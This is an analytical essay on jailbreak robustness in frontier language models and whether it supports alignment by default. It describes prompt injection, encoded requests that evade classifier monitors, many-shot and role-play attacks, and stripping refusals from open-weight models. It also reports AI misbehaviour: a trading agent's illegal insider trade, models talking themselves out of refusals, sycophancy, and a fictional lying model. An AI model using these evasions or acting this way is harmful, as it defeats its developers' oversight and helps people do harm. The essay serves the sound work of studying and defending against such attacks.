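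The time needed to jailbreak a model varies greatly with the type of request. On one model, Davies reported about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some safeguards protect against only one kind of misuse. It may also be easier to block a topic strictly when few people have a legitimate reason to ask about it. Much hacking advice is equally useful to people who defend computer systems, so a strict filter would block many harmless requests.

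The latest models from some developers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about 5 hours. The UK AI Security Institute attributes this difference mostly to how much each company spends on building and testing its defences, and to which of its products get the strongest protections.

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone with a copy can cheaply train away its refusals or switch off the filters around it, and the developer can't patch that copy. According to Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models also did worst in a December 2026 comparison of how models behave as agents.

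Strong safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly and less protected models eventually acquire it. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare. It cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that the buffer may be short.

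### Layers around the model

Much of the recent investment has gone into safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are separate models that monitor conversations and block harmful ones. Companies also ban malicious users and pay outsiders to report jailbreaks so they can fix them quickly. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" instead changes the model itself, training it to reason about safety rules before it answers.

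When a separate classifier checks the model's replies, an attacker has to get the model to comply and also get the reply past the classifier. Suppose 20% of attempts make the model comply, and the classifier misses 5% of harmful replies. If the two failures are independent, 1% of attempts succeed. They often won't be independent, though, because the same trick can defeat both layers.

The UK AI Security Institute says a more capable system may be easier to attack unless its developer also improves the defences. One reason it gives is that the model may understand a language or code that the classifier doesn't, which an attacker can use to talk to the model undetected. Wei and colleagues warned of this in 2023.

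In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks against the classifiers on three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests. The classifiers blocked nearly every exchange for most of the jailbreaks. The main exception was an automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, which got 92% to 100% of the requests past the classifiers. Classifiers separate from the model can thus stop most known jailbreaks and still fail against a skilled attacker with enough resources.

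The evidence that investment drives the gains is mostly indirect. The institute works with developers and can see more of their defences than outsiders can, but it publishes no measure of effort that others could compare with robustness. Its best evidence is that jailbreaking the same model can take 5 hours for one type of request and 10 minutes for another. General capability can't explain this difference, since it is the same for both requests, but targeted safeguards can.

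### The competition behind the weak correlation

The institute tested whether capability makes models robust, using data from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097 for capability and robustness, meaning that a straight-line trend accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness between models. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, with more capable models slightly more robust.

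*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition. For a month in the spring of 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, competing for $171,800 in prizes. In one job, the model worked as a medical clerk and had to keep other patients' records private. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Automated judges first decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and human experts ruled on appeals.

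Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in material the model read while working succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat, which are closer to ordinary jailbreaks.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behaviour produced close to 100% on most models.

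The correlation was between robustness, measured as a model's average success rate against replayed attacks, and capability, measured as its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The correlation was weak; for example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than GPT-4o, although the paper describes it as ten times larger.

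The result has several limits. If the graph includes all 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so capability could account for anything from none of the variation to about 45%. The attacks were mostly prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, and nobody adapted the replayed attacks to each model, although a real attacker would. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held six more rounds by August 2026, but they concentrated on prompt injections hidden in outside material, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

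### Why AI attackers gave a different answer

Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger trend when language models were the attackers. Capability accounted for 83% of the variation in the best attacker's success rate against each target. The upper end of the competition's interval was only 45%, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

One possible reason is that frontier models are too similar in capability for a trend to appear. An R² of 0.83 means that capability accounts for about 4.9 times as much variation as all other factors combined (0.83/0.17). If a group of models covered only a third of the range in capability, that ratio would fall ninefold and R² would be about 0.35. An R² of 0.097 would require a range nearly seven times narrower. The competition's models ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to o3, so a narrower range probably explains only part of the difference.

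Panfilov and colleagues also looked at the worst case for each target, while the competition's correlation used an average over many attacks. But switching the competition to a worst-case measure would make the disagreement larger. People eventually made every model fail on every behaviour, so capability made no difference by that measure.

Differences between the attackers are a more convincing explanation. Many of the AI attackers were less capable than their targets and had a limited number of attempts. The people in the competition could try thousands of times, learn from failures and win money. The benchmark kept only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. Greater capability may protect a model from weak attackers with few attempts but make little difference against skilled attackers with many.

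Panfilov and colleagues' correlation is also stronger because it leaves out the four robust Llama models, and neither study held safety training constant.

### Newer models from different developers

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that how hard a model is to jailbreak depends more on who built it than on when. The study ran 13 published attacks on ten models, using requests from HarmBench.

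| Model | Year | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 61.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 56.6% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 61.8% |

Xu and colleagues describe a large improvement in recent models, which matches the results for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Qwen3-235B, one of the newest and largest models in the table, did no better than Mistral 7B. The averages also hide severe weaknesses to individual attacks. One attack succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while several others almost never worked on it.

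Xu and colleagues hypothesise that the improvement came from training models to reason about safety, testing them extensively before release and combining several defences. Their experiments don't separate the effects of the three.

None of these models was near the frontier by late 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, compares four newer ones. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the tests used 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 guided by an expert.

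The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak was $58 for Grok 4.5 ($24 for hacking alone) and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, since a 0.3% rate would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The test does not measure how far below 0.3% the rate is. The rate could also be zero for these techniques while some other attack works easily.

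FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. The costs therefore indicate how well each system withstands known techniques, and a skilled attacker might do much better. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. OpenAI's heavy use of automated attacks in training and testing GPT-5.6 fits this account.

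Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* shows how much single-message tests can miss. Across 15 closed models, attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time with a single message, and between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time when the attacker kept trying over a conversation. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Switching on reasoning lowered the conversation success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast by almost 45 percentage points.

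The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, it reported a 1.4% chance that a single attempt at a chemical weapons request would succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Cisco's results suggest that both models would fail considerably more often against an attacker who kept trying.

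All of these testers have an interest in alarming results, since Cisco and Gray Swan sell security products and services and FAR.AI is promoting a minimum standard for safeguards. But each tester gave every model the same test, and a general tendency to exaggerate would not by itself favour one developer over another. In all three sets of results, OpenAI's model did better than Google's. The models in each comparison were broadly similar in capability, so the gap is more likely to come from differences in their safeguards.

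### When the newest model does worst

Robustness can also get worse from one release to the next. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) compared three Anthropic models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, using 7,826 harmful requests and two attacks. One attack searched for a successful prompt by adapting to the model's replies, and the other rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges called it harmful. The table lists the models in order of release.

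| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-time persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, replies only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-time persuasion, replies only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's advantage over the older Opus 4.8 under adaptive search came mostly from not replying. When Fable 5 did reply, the search succeeded almost as often as it did against Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, the differences remained even among attempts that got a reply, which suggests that the models respond differently to a plausible excuse.

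Failing to reply protects against harmful requests, but it makes a model less useful if the model also ignores harmless ones. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Franco's test used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5 was more cautious in general.

The apparent decline in robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than the improvement before it. Franco tested Fable 5.1 months later with a newer attacker model, which may have been more persuasive. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised the success of both attacks, and that the gap under adaptive search disappears after excluding attempts that received no reply. But the paper's results still show a gap, 9.7% against 12.1%.

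Franco makes a better argument from the results under adaptive search, where the attack success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker should not make a model look safer, so the new attacker is unlikely to explain everything, but only a test of Fable 5 with the same attacker would settle the question. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 did worse also depends on the judging rule. If one or two judges are enough to count a reply as harmful, Opus 4.8 has the higher failure rate.

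Protection also varied by type of request. Adaptive search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and about 1% of those to either Fable model. But Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of requests for help with psychological manipulation across both attacks.

These results are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Franco counted each harmful reply, whereas FAR.AI required one method to work on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. A model can therefore produce hundreds of harmful replies without having a universal jailbreak. Franco's tests did not cover all the defences in a commercial product or every way around them.

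### More capable models lose less when jailbroken

A successful jailbreak doesn't always get a useful answer. Some jailbreaks make the request so complicated that the model answers badly, an effect that researchers call the "jailbreak tax". Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, measured it on five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of harmless biology questions. They calculated the loss as

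relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

On average, Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five models, lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. On every set of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Most of the jailbreaks used codes to disguise the request, and part of the explanation is that more capable models are better at reading these codes. In a check of transcripts, Opus 4.5 could decode several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Losses were also larger on questions that required more reasoning. In an early test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training still lost 40%.

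The strongest attacks barely reduce the jailbroken model's accuracy. The automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and versions that evaded the classifiers better did not lower it more.

The same jailbreak rate therefore becomes more dangerous as models improve. Suppose attackers try 1,000 times on each of two models and 5% of attempts succeed, giving 50 jailbroken answers from each. If the weaker model normally gets 60% of questions right and loses a third of that accuracy when jailbroken, about 20 of its answers are correct. If the stronger model normally gets 90% right and loses 8% of that accuracy, about 41 are correct. The stronger model can also answer harder questions, so each correct answer may be more useful to an attacker. To keep the number of correct answers at 20, the stronger model's developer would have to halve its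 jailbreak rate.

Zhu and colleagues tested only one model family and assumed that jailbreaks reduce performance equally on harmless and harmful questions. Most of their jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the average loss describes what would happen if similar attacks succeeded again. They advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate this problem in its own models, which makes the warning more credible.

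## Does this evidence count against safe behaviour arriving by default?

Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the idea that scale alone makes a model behave safely under attack. They are weaker evidence against the idea that scale and safety training together will do so, and they are little evidence of whether a model has good aims.

### What the default view claims

People who expect alignment by default disagree about what would bring it about. *Senses of alignment by default* describes a spectrum of five views. The most optimistic is that advanced intelligence entails aligned behaviour, or at least strongly correlates with it. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth asked whether AI would end up aligned if developers kept adding data and compute and used whatever seemed to work. Wentworth thought this plausible but unlikely, and put the chance at about 10%.

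Some later defenders are more confident because they can point to the behaviour of real language models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, that further training quickly gets them to act on it, and that developers can then use each aligned model to help align the next.

One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is a simulated trading agent that made an illegal insider trade when its managers put it under pressure. Instructions that strongly discouraged such behaviour cut the rate to nearly 0%, and instructions that encouraged it raised the rate to nearly 100%. Garriga-Alonso takes this as a sign that the model was trying to do what its managers wanted. But an attacker can exploit a model that follows both kinds of instruction so closely.

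Nicholas Decker, whom Scott Alexander quotes and challenges in *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, expects ordinary engineering to make AI safe, as it did aeroplanes. Engineers tested aeroplanes and fixed one cause of crashes at a time, without a grand theory of crashes.

The case for alignment by default rests on three premises:

- Capable models understand what people want.
- That understanding leads them to act on it.
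- They keep acting on it when someone tries to make them stop.

Jailbreaks are mainly evidence about whether a model's good behaviour holds under pressure. They are weaker evidence about whether the model normally acts on what it understands, and hardly any evidence that it lacks understanding, since many jailbreaks work only because the model understands the request.

There is little sign that scale is enough to make models behave safely without safety training. In Anthropic's early red-teaming study, plain pretrained models became no harder to attack as they grew to 52 billion parameters. Garriga-Alonso defends the more plausible claim that scale works together with fairly ordinary training, and still wants developers to "do all the obvious things for alignment".

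### Which kinds of robustness come with capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They combined 12 tests of ability into a single capability score, choosing the weights that best captured how models differ. This score accounted for 71% of the variation between chat models on those tests. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test across 26 chat models. A positive correlation means more capable models tended to get safer scores.

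| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen because they fooled older models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, rewording and distracting sentences | 0.66 |
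| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger alterations | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting 1,405 templates that people had written | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resisting requests rewritten by another model | −0.43 |
| GCG | Resisting strings found by gradient-based search | −0.28 |

Scores on older robustness tests mostly rise with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks does not. AdvGLUE is little more than an ordinary language test, since its scores have a 0.66 correlation with capability, compared with 0.62 for the original tasks without adversarial changes. A developer could therefore report rising AdvGLUE scores as evidence that robustness comes with scale, even if the model had become no harder to jailbreak.

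Ren and colleagues found the same split in image classifiers. Accuracy on naturally difficult photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, but resistance to images altered by gradient-based search had a correlation of −0.42. Better understanding fixes mistakes that come from poor understanding, but doesn't necessarily help against an attacker who searches for the remaining mistakes.

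The negative correlations for jailbreaks are weak evidence that greater capability makes models easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the strongest correlation, −0.43, runs from about −0.7 to just below zero, and the intervals for the other two include zero. Differences in safety training could also explain why the correlations are negative. Llama 2 7B, one of the 26 models, had a low capability score, and Panfilov and colleagues found early Llama models unusually hard to jailbreak. In the UK AI Security Institute's later competition data, more capable models tended to be slightly harder to jailbreak, with an R² of 0.097. Both results suggest that capability by itself explains little about which models resist jailbreaks.

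Among the other tests in the table, the ETHICS result supports the default view's premise that more capable models understand what people want. But more capable models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, although nobody was attacking them. This is more direct evidence than any jailbreak that a model's understanding can improve without its behaviour improving. The MACHIAVELLI result also suggests this, though scores on that test differed little between models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

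### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Language models may not be capable enough yet for robustness to appear. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and far better at it than any human. The researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, with less than 14% of the compute it took to train KataGo itself.

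The opponent won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, so extra computation during play reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounding and capturing the group. This works because KataGo incorrectly evaluates the danger to the group. Human experts can learn the same trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

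KataGo learned by playing against itself, and looped groups rarely appear in those games. Its developer, David Wu, explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that what the program learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well enough to looped groups. This resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described in language models.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the problem. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, adding looped positions to its training. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained that attacker further, with 8% of the compute used for the defence, it won 92% of games. Another attacker won 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

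They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched fewer positions, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many as that.

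The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. An attacker beat that program in 78% of games, again with a looped group.

These defences did make KataGo harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues found that training against any one fixed attack took little compute. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

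Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), mixed two types of network and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against the network, which is the test that earlier defences had failed. David Wu said in a March 2026 interview (Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*) that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considered the underlying research problem unsolved, because there are too many unusual cases to cover by adding examples.

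Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because an attacker can make only legal moves and the program already trains by playing to win against an opponent. The results therefore refute the general claim that enough skill brings robustness. They are less useful for predicting how robust language models will be, because those models learn from a far wider range of material than one program's games against itself. The attackers could also query KataGo as often as they liked, whereas a company can limit access to its model.

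### What does a jailbreak reveal about a model's aims?

These defeats don't suggest that KataGo was trying to lose, and defenders of alignment by default make a similar point about jailbreaks. Garriga-Alonso thinks that a jailbreak confuses a model about how to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm, but doesn't "turn it evil". On this account, the model is trying to help its user, and more capable models should be harder to confuse.

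In *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, Jeremy Andreoletti defends the opposite view. "Inner misalignment" means that a model learned a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach, and the difference shows only when conditions change, as they do in a jailbreak.

Part of the disagreement is about whom the model should be aligned with. One commenter on *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter* argues that a model that helps a user build a bomb is aligned with that user but misaligned with the company that trained it to refuse. Another replies that it isn't misaligned at all, because a person is using it as a tool against its makers' wishes. The label matters little to whether models will behave safely, because a model with no bad aims can still do great harm by helping the wrong person.

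Misplaced helpfulness towards the user can't explain every failure either. In a prompt injection, the model follows a stranger's instructions against its user's interests. Some models fail even without an attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that after training on harmless mathematics or coding problems, reasoning models sometimes argued themselves out of refusing harmful requests, for example by assuming without evidence that the user had a good reason. That still looks more like excessive helpfulness than malice, but it shows that later training can weaken safe behaviour by accident.

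Another objection is that refusal is only a trained rule, so its failure is weak evidence about a model's deeper values. Safety training is shallow, which supports this objection, and a jailbreak may suppress a refusal while the model still recognises the harm.

If so, jailbreaks are weaker evidence of bad values, but this does little to support the view that safe behaviour arrives by default. On that view, a model that knows what is harmful will avoid it. A model that recognises a harmful request and complies anyway is a counterexample, at least while it is under attack. And if the usual training teaches mostly a reflex, good behaviour in ordinary use is also weaker evidence of good values.

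A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment* defends the default view in another way, arguing that a language model can play many characters and that some jailbreaks get it to play one with no scruples. The helpful and harmless assistant may have kept its values but no longer be the one answering. Andreoletti replies that people need the whole system to be safe, so developers would have to give the assistant good values and also keep it in charge during an attack. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence that keeping it in charge is not easy, but only weak evidence that its values are bad. That seems about right, since a role-play attack shows directly that another character can take over.

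It may also be possible to make any language model say almost anything. A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* points out that someone who can directly set the numbers representing a single token can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. If so, the existence of a successful attack is almost no evidence about a model's values. Better evidence comes from how hard the attack is to find and what kind of input it takes. A meaningless string found by a long search is weaker evidence than an ordinary excuse that a decent person would see through. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covers the same experiments as Franco's paper, disguising the text of a request now almost never works on those models, while a persuasive context sometimes does.

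Fraudsters deceive honest people and optical illusions fool everyone, so a model shouldn't have to resist every trick for its values to count as good. Tseng and colleagues used a fairer standard for Go programs, asking whether they made losing blunders that a human would not. Many language models fail a similar test. They can be led to comply with harmful requests by hundreds of examples of someone else complying, which would be unlikely to persuade a decent person.

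Even a model as hard to fool as a person would be a greater risk than one person, because an attacker can restart the conversation from scratch thousands of times, and a trick that works on one copy will usually work on every other copy. The fact that people can be fooled too is a good reason not to infer bad values from a successful jailbreak, but it doesn't make the model's behaviour safe.

### Could a model that resists every jailbreak still be unsafe?

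*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional future in which jailbreaks are no longer much of a problem but alignment still is. In July 2027, a company called OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is "extremely robust to jailbreaks", so terrorists can't get much use out of it while it runs on the company's servers. This protection depends on keeping the model's parameters secret. When an outside evaluator retrains the model on public data about biological weapons, the model gives detailed instructions for making one. In August, OpenBrain assures the US president that the jailbreaks typical of earlier models have been "hammered out".

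The company is much less sure about the aims of Agent-3, the more capable model behind Agent-3-mini. Researchers catch Agent-3 lying less often as its honesty training continues, but they can't tell from its behaviour in tests whether it has become more honest or better at lying. The scenario therefore doesn't support the idea that a jailbreak-proof model must be aligned.

By late 2026, the strongest safeguards made it look possible that a few products would be extremely robust by mid-2027, but there was no sign that anyone had eliminated jailbreaks. The dates are not firm predictions, since the forecasters moved their median estimate back by a year and a half in July 2025.

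Outside the scenario too, how well a model resists jailbreaks is weak evidence about whether its aims are good. A model with bad aims could reliably refuse to help criminals, because helping them would not further its own plans. Filters can also make a product hard to jailbreak without changing the model's aims.

### Scale as a multiplier of safety effort

The evidence counts less against safe behaviour arriving by default if scale makes safety training more effective. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks. Garriga-Alonso calls the study's overall result "basically a wash", because attackers still had the advantage.

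Suppose a small model must train on 10,000 adversarial examples to become robust, and a large one on only 2,500 (both figures are invented). A developer with 2,500 examples could make only the large model robust, and a developer with none could make neither robust. In this case, scale would make safety work more effective, but developers would still have to do it.

This fits Anthropic's early red-teaming study, in which larger models did better on one measure only after RLHF. It would also explain why large models from different developers can vary so much in robustness. But a model's ability to learn from fewer examples can also help an attacker, as it did in many-shot jailbreaking of the larger Claude 2.0 models.

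OpenAI used so much compute to attack its own models that the effort behind the most robust systems is also hard to call ordinary or small. These systems are therefore not examples of alignment by default, if that means safe behaviour with little effort aimed at safety.

A defender could answer, along the lines of Decker's comparison with aviation, that companies will make the effort anyway because they want to sell safe products. Some have, but the low cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 suggests that commercial pressure has not been enough to protect every leading system.

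Jailbreaks are also unusually well suited to being fixed one at a time, because outsiders look for them, report them and can show that they work, usually before anyone has done serious harm. If a model had bad aims but behaved well whenever someone tested it, its developer would see no failure to fix.
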